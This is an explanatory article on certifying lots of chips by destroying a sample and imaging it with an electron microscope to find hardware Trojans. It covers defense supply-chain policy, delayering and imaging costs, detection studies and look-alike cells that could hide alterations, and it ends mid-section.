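# Destroying a sample of chips to certify the rest: what it can and cannot show

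## Why buyers destroy some chips to vouch for others

Destructive inspection checks whether a factory has built a computer chip as its designer drew it. A laboratory strips off the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which can show features of a few nanometres, and compares the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so a buyer who receives a thousand chips can inspect only a few of them, and has to judge the fielded chips, the ones that go into service, by what the laboratory finds in those few.

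The method matters most to buyers who depend on a factory they do not control and have reason to fear sabotage. These buyers are usually armed forces.

### From layout file to lot

A chip starts as a specification of what it has to do, how fast, and within what limits of power, size and cost. Engineers turn the specification into logic, then into circuits, and finally into a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. Villasenor (2013), in *Compromised By Design?*, says the factory receives the shapes and positions of all the silicon and metal structures it must build. The drawing does not show what the shapes do, though someone with enough time and money can work it out.

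A mask maker then produces a set of masks, stencils that each print one layer of the design. The factory uses them to build up the layers on a wafer, a silicon disc that carries many copies of the chip, called dies. After an electrical check on the wafer, workers cut the dies apart, seal each one in a package with metal contacts, test it again and ship it. A lot is a batch of chips that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole.

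One company seldom does all of this, mostly because factories are so expensive. In the 1980s a factory could cost a little over $200 million in 2013 dollars. Villasenor notes that by 2013 the research firm Gartner expected the average cost to reach $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020. Many chip companies own no factory and send their layout files to a foundry, which builds other firms' designs under contract. Masks, packaging and testing may each involve another firm, often in another country, and every handover gives someone a chance to change the product.

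### A change that testing misses

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, a briefing from the US military's research agency, drew a very small one. An added circuit compares the data passing through the chip with the number 234. For any other data, the circuit outputs 0 and the chip works as designed. When 234 arrives, the output becomes 1, and a second added gate inverts a control signal labelled WE, the usual abbreviation for "write enable", which lets a memory store a value. The memory then stores a value it should have ignored, or ignores one it should have stored. Collins also drew a version with no trigger, which inverts a signal all the time, so any test that exercised that signal would expose it.

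Factories test their chips electrically, but testing everything a large modern chip can do would take many years even on the fastest equipment. Villasenor explains that test engineers therefore feed the chip a small fraction of the possible inputs and infer how it will behave on the others. This works for accidental flaws because they tend to affect many inputs, some of which will be in the test set. But a deliberately planted trigger can affect exactly one input, so the tests may miss it.

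An adversary can easily make a trigger value too long to find by trying every possibility. Collins's number fits in eight bits, so a tester could try all 256 values in an instant. A 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, which would take some 585 years to search at a billion tries a second. Comparing the longer number takes only a few hundred more transistors, on a chip that may have billions. Villasenor also describes triggers that no list of input values would cover, such as a calendar date or the chip's arrival near certain GPS coordinates.

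Inspecting a chip's structure avoids the need to guess which input triggers a hidden circuit. The comparison circuit in Collins's example takes up space on the die whether or not 234 ever arrives, and an inspector who knows what should be there can notice the extra gates without knowing what they do or what triggers them. Some alterations leave much less to see. Villasenor mentions university researchers who weakened a chip's encryption by changing the electrical behavior of certain transistors, without adding circuitry.

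Physical investigation, including destructive analysis with a scanning electron microscope, is also slow and expensive, according to a US Navy laboratory speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). It requires trained staff, knowledge of the intended design, and a known good chip for comparison. Engineers often call the trusted layout file or trusted chip used for comparison the "golden" reference.

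### Two separate questions

A buyer who has destroyed ten chips and found nothing wrong needs to know whether the inspection would have detected an alteration in those chips, and whether those chips are representative of the rest.

The laboratory must be able to find a Trojan in the chips it destroys and know whether the remaining chips match them, and solving one problem does not help with the other. Suppose the lot holds 1,000 chips and the laboratory destroys ten, chosen at random. If an adversary altered every chip, the laboratory has ten chances to see the Trojan, so even a mediocre inspection may be enough. If the adversary altered only one chip, there is a 99% chance that it is not among the ten, in which case even a perfect inspection would miss it. In 2007, Collins's list of technical challenges for DARPA's TRUST program included both taking a chip apart at a reasonable cost and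 in a reasonable time, and determining whether all the chips on a single wafer are identical.

Manufacturers have long used sampling to check for ordinary defects, which come from dust, drifting temperatures and worn equipment. The rate of these defects does not depend on how many chips the buyer plans to examine. A factory that has been spoiling 3% of its chips will probably spoil about 3% of the next lot, whether the buyer samples ten chips or a hundred.

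None of that applies to sabotage. An adversary who knows that the buyer destroys ten chips in every thousand can choose how many to alter accordingly. Altering fewer chips lowers the risk of discovery, but also the chance that one of them ends up in equipment worth attacking. The buyer has to pick the chips at random, because an adversary who could predict the selection would run no risk of discovery. Past lots without a Trojan are weak evidence that the next one is clean, since the adversary may have been waiting for an order that mattered.

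A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that an adversary with insight into American detection methods could tailor an attack to evade them. It wanted those methods kept secret. That may be feasible for a laboratory technique, but a sampling rule is harder to hide because it may be written into a contract, and a supplier can partly infer it from what the customer orders. It is safer to assume that the adversary knows the rule.

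### Why armed forces have this problem

The task force was responding to the military's loss of leverage as a chip buyer. In the 1970s the military bought about 7% of all chips; by 2005 its share was 1% or 2%. The later figure comes from an estimate of roughly $3.6 billion in defense-related demand, compared with world sales of $214 billion. Only $300 million to $400 million of that demand was for custom chips, and the task force thought even this was probably too high. The military needed small numbers of these chips for equipment such as radars, encryption devices and satellite-navigation equipment, while the industry was building ever larger plants for ever larger production runs. A set of masks for the most advanced process then in use cost more than $1 million, however few chips the customer wanted.

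Production was also leaving the country. The task force expected the United States to have 16 advanced plants by the end of 2005, and thought that one, or at most three, of them could make trusted chips for the military. It warned that "Trojan horses" might appear in chips from foreign plants and disrupt military systems at critical moments. It also warned that saboteurs could shorten a component's life by slightly changing the manufacturing process or the spacing of lines.

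The Board wrote that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could be relied on to detect unwanted alterations. It gave little support for the second claim. The footnote cites a single slide by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, about tests that leave the chip intact. Goodall argued that electrical testing probably belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution, and that acoustic or high-energy imaging would have to resolve individual devices through the package and the upper layers. These are serious objections to non-destructive testing, but they don't apply to a laboratory that removes the package and the upper layers first. The slide doesn't establish how well destructive inspection works, and the Board gave no measurements of its own.

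### The alternative: factories the buyer trusts

The Board's preferred solution was to control the factory, which the Pentagon had already begun to do. According to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025), the Pentagon set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the National Security Agency in 2004 and signed a ten-year contract with IBM as its sole provider of secure foundry services. The government paid for factory time in advance and lost any time it did not use. Workers with security clearances handled the product, and accountability controls were meant to guarantee that IBM had made each part as expected.

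The program later expanded to include design, packaging and test firms. NDIA (2023), a trade association, counted 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023, 16 of them foundries. To be accredited, a supplier needs cleared facilities and staff, quality and configuration management systems, and a chain-of-custody plan (NDIA, 2024). These requirements cover the people and procedures that produce a chip, while inspection examines the chip itself.

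A trusted factory is useful only while it can make the chip the buyer needs. IBM passed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. After that, Blessing writes, the trusted-foundry contracts could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips. The Defense Department signed a new ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries in 2023 for chips at 12 nanometres and larger, and in 2024 awarded Intel $3 billion to supply finer ones under a program called Secure Enclave. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a later Defense Science Board task force judged the capital cost of a government factory infeasible and recommended a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust.

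Officials once planned to drop the trusted foundry model. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes documents in which they proposed to replace "outdated security protocols" with "Quantitative Assurance". But under the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), custom chips for critical systems must still come from an accredited supplier. If none is available, the purchase needs approval from the head of the military service or agency concerned, who must first weigh the risks. These systems include nuclear weapons and nuclear command, control and communications.

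A second instruction, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), keeps that rule and adds two other routes for the department's wider chip needs. One is a risk-based method with the approval of the service or agency head. The other is "evidence-based assurance", which means justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data, including test and verification results. The instruction doesn't specify an inspection technique or how many chips to examine, so a program that wanted to rely on a destroyed sample would have to make its own argument for what the sample proves.

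Policy in 2026 has moved toward closer control of suppliers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026) reports that an order of July 20 directs the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) to tighten its use of sourcing waivers and vet suppliers in more detail. The order covers defense supply chains generally, and most of its demands on contractors take effect only once the department writes them into regulations and contracts. For custom chips, new National Security Agency guidance still requires accredited suppliers unless a program requests a waiver, according to the technology company Rambus.

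All of this covers a small part of what the military uses. The trusted-supplier rule applies to custom chips, and participants in the National Academies workshop said that most chips in critical systems are off-the-shelf. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) that the Defense Department's chip agency bought a little over $400 million of chips from accredited suppliers from fiscal 2020 through 2024. The department estimates that 88% of the world's chip production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

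### A trusted design and an untrusted factory

Destructive inspection addresses the first of three cases Collins set out, in which the buyer trusts the chip's design but not the factory. The buyer needs to know whether the delivered chip does what the design calls for "and nothing more". Collins assumed that the adversary is a state with a modern semiconductor industry and the talent, manpower and patience to do serious harm. The danger also extends to delivery. Collins asked whether packaging might add features to a chip or misidentify it, and the Defense Science Board rated the delivery of finished chips as very high risk.

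The other two cases concerned errors or sabotage in the design and in the data that configures a programmable chip. Comparison cannot reveal a flaw in the design. If a rogue engineer slipped a Trojan into the layout file, it would be on the masks, on every die and in the reference, so every chip would pass. Off-the-shelf chips pose a related difficulty because their buyer usually has no layout file and must find a chip to trust as the reference.

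Trusting the design is a large assumption. A company designing a big chip typically buys many of its blocks from other firms, as files of code, and some of those firms subcontract in turn. Villasenor argues that this makes design more vulnerable than manufacturing. A saboteur at the factory has only shapes to work from and would have to reconstruct what they do before adding anything useful, whereas an engineer on the design team already knows where a few extra gates would go unnoticed. This is a good reason to check designs as well as chips, but a weaker reason to worry less about factories, because the factory saboteur would need time, money and expertise, and the adversary Collins had in mind has all three.

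## How a chip is taken apart and compared with its design

To compare a suspect chip with a trusted layout file, a laboratory has to produce pictures of the chip that line up with the layout. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides the work into five steps: preparing the sample, photographing it, joining the photographs, recognizing the features in them and recovering the circuit. A buyer who has the layout file can skip the last step and compare the features with the layout. A buyer without the file has to recover the circuit and then work out what it does, which is much more work.

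### Opening the package and removing the layers

Most packages are plastic, and technicians dissolve them in acid. The acid leaves the die inside unharmed, according to Torrance and James's *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, an account from the reverse-engineering company Chipworks. Opening a ceramic package usually takes heat or mechanical force.

The laboratory then needs to know the thickness and material of each layer. The layout file gives only the shapes on each layer as seen from above, so technicians often use up one chip by cutting it in half and examining the cut edge under a microscope.

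A chip's transistors sit at the bottom, on the silicon. Layers of metal wiring sit above them, joined by vertical connectors called vias. The industry names each manufacturing generation, or node, by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning smaller features. Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, took apart a circuit block with 11 metal layers, 10 via layers, two layers of polysilicon (the material of the transistors' gates) and one of active silicon. They photographed these 24 layers and rebuilt the full design from the pictures.

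Technicians expose each layer with liquid chemicals, plasma, abrasive polishing or ion beams. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, even though the materials wear away at different rates. Torrance and James describe a 65 nm phone chip with metal layers between 0.15 and 1.4 micrometres thick and some insulating films as thin as 47 nanometres. They say a modern laboratory has over a hundred recipes for removing layers.

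If a layer is removed unevenly, one photograph shows parts of two layers. If the removal goes too deep, it destroys wiring that nobody has photographed yet. Residue and dust can hide features. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) warn in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that a single scratch from dust can ruin a sample.

Laboratories therefore like having spare chips. Botero, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, repeat a recommendation to have at least one die per layer. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, say that full reverse engineering takes tens of chips because technicians destroy many while finding the right recipe.

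A buyer who hands over ten chips may get fewer than ten inspections, because a laboratory may take each layer from a different die and so inspect a composite rather than a single chip. This makes no difference if all the chips in the lot are the same. But if the adversary altered only some of them, the inspection could miss the Trojan, because the altered die might supply a layer on which it does not show while a clean die supplies the layer on which it would have.

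### Working from the front or the back

Technicians working from the front must remove every layer of wiring, starting at the top, before they reach the transistors. From the back, they remove the plain silicon underneath the chip and see the transistors first. Vashistha and colleagues consider the back easier because it doesn't require stripping different materials one by one. They thinned the silicon under a smart-card chip to 1 or 2 micrometres.

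The main difficulty is that a die bends as it gets thinner. A tool that cuts along a flat plane then removes too much in some places and too little in others, so Vashistha and colleagues used one that measures the curve and adjusts as it cuts. In another project, Chivas, DiBattista and colleagues combined automated thinning from the back with ion-beam delayering and automated SEM imaging.

A picture taken from the back of the chip shows how the standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks that designers build chips from, are laid out on the silicon. Vias appear as bright dots and the insulation between transistors as gray areas. Vashistha and colleagues argue that this view is enough to detect most Trojans, since nearly all of them change the transistor layer. They name one exception, a Trojan that makes the chip wear out early, for example through thinner wires.

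That argument overstates what the back view can show in at least one respect. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found pairs of cells that look the same, or almost the same, from the back but do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. An adversary could swap one for the other and leave little or no visible trace from the back. A laboratory that also wants to check the wiring has to photograph the metal layers, whichever side it starts from.

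### Photographing the chip in tiles

Optical microscopes were good enough until the 0.25-micrometre generation, according to Torrance and James. Imaging smaller features requires a scanning electron microscope, which captures only a small part of the die at a time. It therefore steps across the surface in a grid, taking thousands of overlapping pictures, or tiles, of each layer.

The operator chooses how much of the die each tile covers, how long the beam rests on each pixel and how strong the beam is. A stronger beam reaches deeper. From the back of the smart-card chip, a 5-kilovolt beam showed the transistor layer, while a 10-kilovolt beam also showed features in the layers beyond it. Resting longer on each pixel reduces noise but takes more time and can let charge build up on the surface and distort the image. Residue from poor delayering makes the charging worse.

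These choices greatly affect the imaging time. Vashistha and colleagues imaged one layer of a die 1.5 mm on a side. With tiles 500 micrometres wide and one microsecond per pixel, this took 54 seconds, but images taken at these settings are too blurred to reveal alterations. With tiles 20 micrometres wide and 32 microseconds per pixel, it took more than 265 hours, or 11 days. Botero and colleagues, citing the same project, give over 30 days for one layer at high quality, which is much longer than any time in Vashistha and colleagues' table.

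### Stitching the tiles and aligning them with the layout

Software joins the tiles by finding where their overlapping edges match best. Each join can be slightly off, and the errors add up across a large grid, so better programs adjust many tiles at once. If the laboratory has photographed several layers, it must also line them up so that each via meets the right wires above and below.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, describes the next steps for four chips photographed from the back. One group had changed a few cells in the design files, so that the files no longer matched the chips, and a second group had to find the differences. The second group's software read the position and type of every cell from the layout file. It then flipped the photograph, because a view from the back is a mirror image, and rotated it. Stitching errors had also stretched the photograph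 into a slight trapezoid, which the group corrected with a perspective transformation. Once the photograph lined up with the layout, the software could cut out a small picture of every cell.

### Matching the cells and wires

Puschner and colleagues used two tests. The first was meant to detect added logic. Chips contain filler cells, which occupy unused space and do nothing, and an adversary can replace them with new circuitry. Working cells contain vias, so the software flagged any supposed filler cell in which it found vias.

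The second test looked for replaced cells. The software compared each cell with a reference picture of the same type, and if the match was poor, it compared only the positions of the vias. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the reference picture was the first example of that type on the chip. This is a reasonable shortcut if the adversary has changed very few cells, but the test could fail if that first example was one of them. Dorschel and colleagues average many examples instead, which also removes much of the noise.

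Both tests produce a list of suspicious cells, which an analyst has to examine to tell sabotage from false alarms. Debris or dust caused 161 false alarms among 3.4 million cells.

Wires need a different method because they have no standard shapes. Software first marks which parts of the picture are metal and which are insulation, a step called segmentation. The laboratory can then compare the marked wires with those in the layout file. A speck that seems to bridge two wires, or a gap that seems to cut one, changes the circuit read from the picture, while a slightly ragged edge does not. Researchers therefore often count false connections, false breaks, and missing or invented wires instead of wrong pixels.

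### What it costs in time and money

The four chips studied by Puschner and colleagues allow a comparison between manufacturing generations. The times cover only the bottom layer, and the hours per square millimetre are the microscope time divided by the area.

| Generation | Cells | Area | Microscope time | Hours per mm² | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 16 | 2 hours |
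| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 12 | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 50 | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 37 | 4 hours |

The two newer generations took two to four times as long per square millimetre as the two older ones. But the 40 nm chip was slower than the 28 nm one, probably because the operators' settings matter as much as the size of the features.

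Botero and colleagues put the typical price of renting an SEM at about €100 an hour. At that rate, microscope time for each of these chips would cost between €2,300 and €5,300, excluding staff, sample preparation and any chips the technicians ruin.

Preparation times vary widely. In one case cited by Botero and colleagues, technicians took a little over eight hours to prepare four layers of a 130 nm chip with a die of about half a square millimetre (232 minutes for the second metal layer, 199 for the first, 26 for the polysilicon and 42 for the active silicon). More generally, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) say in *SAMSEM* that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months. Karadağ and colleagues add that the equipment costs millions of dollars, which is one reason these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain work.

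The imaging time for a larger chip is easy to estimate. It depends on the number of layers (L), the area of the die (A), the width of a pixel (p) and the time the beam spends on each pixel (d):

time = L × (A / p²) × d

An electron microscope that spends one microsecond on each 10-nanometre pixel would take about 69 hours to scan one layer of a die 5 mm on a side. The layer covers 25 mm², and each square millimetre contains 10 billion pixels, so the beam scans 250 billion pixels in 250,000 seconds. If the die has 24 layers, as in the 45 nm block, scanning all of them would take 1,667 hours.

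Moving the stage and overlapping the tiles take extra time. At almost the same settings, Vashistha and colleagues needed about 1.4 times as long as the formula predicts. With that allowance, photographing the 1.5 million tiles, each 20 micrometres wide, would take about 2,400 hours, or 100 days of continuous running. Renting the microscope for that long would cost about €240,000. Photographing only the bottom layer would take four days and cost about €10,000.

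The upper layers of wiring are coarser, so the laboratory could image them with larger pixels. If it used 20-nanometre pixels for half of the layers, each of those would take a quarter as long, and the total would fall to about 62 days. Finer features would need smaller pixels, and 5-nanometre pixels would quadruple the time.

The estimate is probably too low for real work. It implies about four hours per square millimetre for each layer, whereas Puschner and colleagues took between 12 and 50. At their rate for the 28 nm chip, the bottom layer alone would take 39 days. Microscopes with many beams are much faster, but they were not widely available when Botero and colleagues wrote, and cost several times as much as a standard SEM at the time. A buyer planning to inspect ten chips therefore has to choose between examining one layer of each quickly and examining perhaps one or two in full.

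### Recovering a circuit without the layout file

A laboratory with a layout file only has to check the chip against it for differences. Without the file, it has to work out what is on the chip, starting with the cells. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that someone must identify each type of cell by hand and work out its function once, after which software can find the other copies. Researchers have since automated part of this by searching the pictures for repeated patterns. The laboratory then traces every wire and via to produce a netlist, a list of the logic gates and the connections between them.

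Mistakes are much harder to find without the layout file. When the laboratory has the file and software misreads a cell, the result is a mismatch at a known place, and someone can look again. Without the file, the mistake goes into the netlist as an ordinary-looking gate. Torrance and James describe software that catches mistakes that break basic rules, such as leaving a wire with nothing at the end of it, but it can't catch a mistake that produces a plausible circuit.

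Botero and colleagues cite an estimate that reverse engineering can recover the building blocks of any chip with up to 99% accuracy, given enough time and resources. If that meant one cell in a hundred was misidentified, the results for the 28 nm chip in the table would contain nearly 15,000 misidentified cells, while a Trojan may need only a few cells.

Even a perfect netlist doesn't show which gates the designer intended. It has no names, comments, or boundaries between parts of the design. Experienced analysts have to arrange it into readable diagrams, often with help from datasheets, technical papers and patents, and then decide whether any of the circuitry has no good reason to be there.

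Buyers of commercial off-the-shelf chips usually don't have the layout file. They can pay to have one chip's design fully recovered and, if the analysts find nothing wrong, use that chip as the reference for the others. Or they can skip the recovery and compare the chips with one another. Vashistha and colleagues had no layout file for their smart card either, so they did something similar, using slow, high-quality images as the reference and editing Trojans into faster, rougher ones.

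Comparing chips with one another takes far less work than recovering a circuit, and it can reveal a chip that someone altered after the manufacturer finalized the design. But it offers almost no help to a buyer who suspects the manufacturer itself, because a Trojan in the original design would be in every chip.

### Machine learning for SEM images

Inspecting one chip often produces hundreds of gigabytes of pictures, too many for people to search by eye. Software can mark the wires, but a program that works on one chip often fails on the next because materials, preparation and microscope settings change how the wires look. So laboratories usually mark some pictures from each layer by hand and train a model on them.

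Gehrmann and colleagues tried to avoid that repeated work. They took Segment Anything Model 2, which Meta developed to pick out objects in ordinary photographs, and trained it further on SEM pictures of chips. Their collection covered 48 metal layers from 14 chips, whose generations ranged from 200 nm to 20 nm. During training they penalized false connections and false breaks as well as wrong pixels.

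After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on other pictures of the same seven, compared with 4.44% for the best earlier method that the team could reproduce. On the seven chips not used in training, its error rate was 5.53%, compared with 22.25% for the earlier method. Training on all 14 chips lowered the model's error rate to 0.62%.

For a buyer inspecting a new design, the more relevant error rate is 5.53%. A buyer with a layout file would have a lot of checking to do at that rate, because each error looks like a possible alteration. The same rate would be a serious problem for someone recovering a circuit without a file. The model also marks only the wires, because Gehrmann and colleagues consider vias easy enough to find by other means.

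Progress is slow partly because laboratories can rarely share their images. Gehrmann and colleagues published their model but, for legal reasons, not their images. Karadağ and colleagues examined 30 sets of published tools and data from across the field and could reproduce the main results with only seven of them.

Two other papers explore ways around the shortage. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses artificial pictures for training. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies federated learning, in which several laboratories train one model together without sharing their pictures.

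### Chips below 28 nm

Published research lags well behind current manufacturing. Most of the studies that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed covered chips from the 180 nm to 28 nm generations, which date from 1999 to 2010. Only four covered chips at 22 nm or below, where the transistors have a raised, fin-like shape. None covered the newer design, introduced around 2022, in which the gate surrounds the channel. Another 39 papers did not give the chip's generation, and government laboratories may have done unpublished work.

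The best result in comparing a chip with its layout file comes from Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction of the Front-End-of-Line and Middle-of-Line*. They delayered and photographed a large region of a custom 14 nm chip, rebuilt its layout and found a 100% match with the original file. The comparison covered the transistors and the lowest contact layers, but not the metal wiring above them. *Xe Plasma FIB Delayering of IC Based on 14 nm Node Technology* describes using an ion beam to delayer an area several hundred micrometres across on a commercial Intel processor.

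In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale and on a newer generation of chip. Four of the five work for Varioscale, a company that develops delayering tools. The team worked from the back of the chip, partly because the wiring nearest the transistors is so thin and even that an ion beam can remove it cleanly. Water vapor made the different materials wear away at similar rates, and the operators used ultraviolet light from the surface to identify which material the beam had reached. However, the gas they used to remove the last of the silicon also etched away the transistors' fins, leaving only the insulation around them.

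The pictures were clear enough to show individual wires and vias in a block of memory. But in the second metal layer, the brightness varied so much along the wires that extracting them with conventional software would have been difficult or impossible, and the team thought machine learning was more promising. Some areas also wore away more slowly and kept material from the layer above. The team showed that it could delayer a whole 10 nm chip, but it did not compare the result with a layout file.

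## How often inspecting one chip finds an alteration

The sensitivity of an inspection, s, is the probability that inspecting an altered chip reveals the alteration. If a laboratory inspected 100 altered chips and found the alteration in 80, its sensitivity would be about 80%.

To measure sensitivity, someone has to create known differences between chips and their designs, and someone else must look for them without knowing where they are. Puschner and colleagues ran such a test on their four chips in 2023, partly because they knew of almost no public case study of the whole process with published data.

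### Forty changes in four chips

The team changed the design files rather than the chips because nobody can build a Trojan into a finished chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and edited the files after receiving the chips from the factory. The team then treated the real chip as the sabotaged one and the edited file as the unaltered design.

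Moos made ten edits to each file, at random positions. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the data record published by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, says each edit swapped one cell for another of the same size. Four of the ten edits put a filler cell in the file where the chip had a working one, as if logic had been added to the chip. The other six put the wrong type of working cell in the file, as if a cell on the chip had been replaced. Across all the files, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the chips, or about one in 85,000.

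The software's tests for added and replaced cells, run on pictures of the bottom layer, gave these results:

| Generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 0.030% |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 0.001% |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 0.002% |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 0.025% |

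Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, missing only three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They found every added cell, and one member of the team told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that added cells are the most likely form of Trojan.

The software also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 unaltered cells. The same team member said the three larger chips produced a few dozen, which people could quickly sort out by hand, but the team's results give 157, which is still manageable. On the 28 nm chip, an analyst would have had to find seven real changes in a list of 367. The software would have flagged something on all four chips even if Moos had changed nothing, so the verdict on a chip depends on the person who reviews the list.

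### What 37 out of 40 measures

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, a detection rate of 92.5%. Because the sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 79.6% to 98.4%. A team with a true rate of 79.6% would have a 2.5% chance of finding 37 or more, and one with a true rate of 98.4% would have a 2.5% chance of finding 37 or fewer.

The calculation treats all 40 changes as equally hard to find, which they clearly were not. The team found all 34 of the changes that were not replaced cells at 28 nm, and only half of the six that were. Separate intervals are more informative, though wider:

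| Changes | Found | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37 of 40 | 79.6% to 98.4% |
| Added cells, all chips | 16 of 16 | 79.4% to 100% |
| Replaced cells, all chips | 21 of 24 | 67.6% to 97.3% |
| Replaced cells, 28 nm only | 3 of 6 | 11.8% to 88.2% |

A buyer with a 28 nm chip who fears replaced cells should use the last row, which excludes very little.

These are also rates per change, whereas sensitivity is a rate per chip. An inspector needs to find only one change to know that someone has altered the chip. Each chip in the test had ten changes and the team found at least seven of them, so it would have caught all four chips. If a Trojan consists of k changes and the laboratory finds each with probability d, independently of the others, then

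s = 1 − (1 − d)<sup>k</sup>

With d at 50%, a Trojan made of one replaced cell would escape half the time, while one made of five would escape about 3% of the time. The 3% figure holds only if the misses are independent. The laboratory will miss all five cells if an adversary builds the whole Trojan from changes it can't see.

How the team picked the changes matters even more than how many there were. Puschner and colleagues call them "surrogates" for Trojans, and Moos placed them at random. Most types of cell look different from one another, so a random exchange will usually be fairly easy to spot. An adversary can study the same kind of photographs as the inspector and pick an exchange that barely shows. The 92.5% is therefore an estimate for changes like those Moos made, and a confidence interval around it doesn't account for changes chosen because they are hard to find.

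The team also looked for deviations only within each chip's standard-cell area, according to All About Circuits. Memory blocks and the circuits that connect a chip to the outside world usually lie elsewhere, and a picture of the bottom layer does not show the upper wiring. The test therefore provides no evidence about changes in those places.

### Cells that look the same

The three misses at 28 nm may have happened because the photographs were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because the cells themselves were too similar. In its statement, Ruhr University Bochum favored the first explanation and suggested using microscopes made for imaging chips, a clean room to keep dust away, and machine learning.

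In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues used the same photographs to investigate how similar the cell types are once the noise in individual pictures is removed. For each type, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave a map of where the vias in that type of cell should be. They checked every map by hand and had to correct fewer than 10%.

They then compared the maps two at a time. Two vias match if they lie within half of the chip's minimum feature spacing of each other. The similarity score is the number of matching vias divided by the number of different via positions in the two cells together:

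similarity = matching vias / all via positions in either cell

A score of 0 means no vias match, and a score of 1 means they all do. In one example, 12 of 16 positions matched, for a score of 0.75. The team compared only cells of the same width, because a wider or narrower cell would not fit in the gap, and only cells with different functions, because swapping two cells with the same function would achieve nothing.

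Most pairs scored low, but three of the four chips had at least one pair with a perfect score. The last column of the table gives the number of cells on each chip whose type is in such a pair.

| Generation | Average score | Pairs scoring 1.00 | Functions of those pairs | Cells with a double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR | 8,298 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | (highest score 0.97) | 0 |
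| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | tie-high and tie-low | 31 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | four buffer and inverter, one XOR and XNOR | 9,631 |

In each of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. A tie-high cell supplies a constant 1, and a tie-low cell supplies a constant 0. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions".

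The number of pairs is a poor guide to how exposed a chip is. The 28 nm chip has five pairs and the 90 nm chip has one, but that one pair appears so often that 1.8% of the 90 nm chip's cells have a double, compared with 0.7% on the 28 nm chip. On the 40 nm chip, only 31 of more than 900,000 cells have a double.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse as features shrink, because denser cells have to follow a more regular pattern. That is plausible, but they have little evidence for it. They examined one cell library per generation, and the three older ones show no steady trend. The 65 nm library has no perfect pair, and the 40 nm library has the fewest highly similar cells. They report that another group studied a 55 nm library and also found no identical via patterns. The jump at 28 nm may be due to that particular library.

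### What the old and new methods miss

A similarity score compares averages, but an inspector has to judge individual cells in imperfect photographs, so Dorschel and colleagues simulated a very large number of replacements. For each of the ten most similar pairs on each chip, they pretended that the file gave each cell of one type the other type's name, and counted how often the software accepted the false name.

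The two methods from 2023 did badly. Matching whole pictures missed almost every exchange among the ten pairs at 90 nm and most at 40 nm. Matching only the pattern of vias missed exchanges in all ten pairs at 28 nm. It did better at 90 nm, but only from the fifth most similar pair onward.

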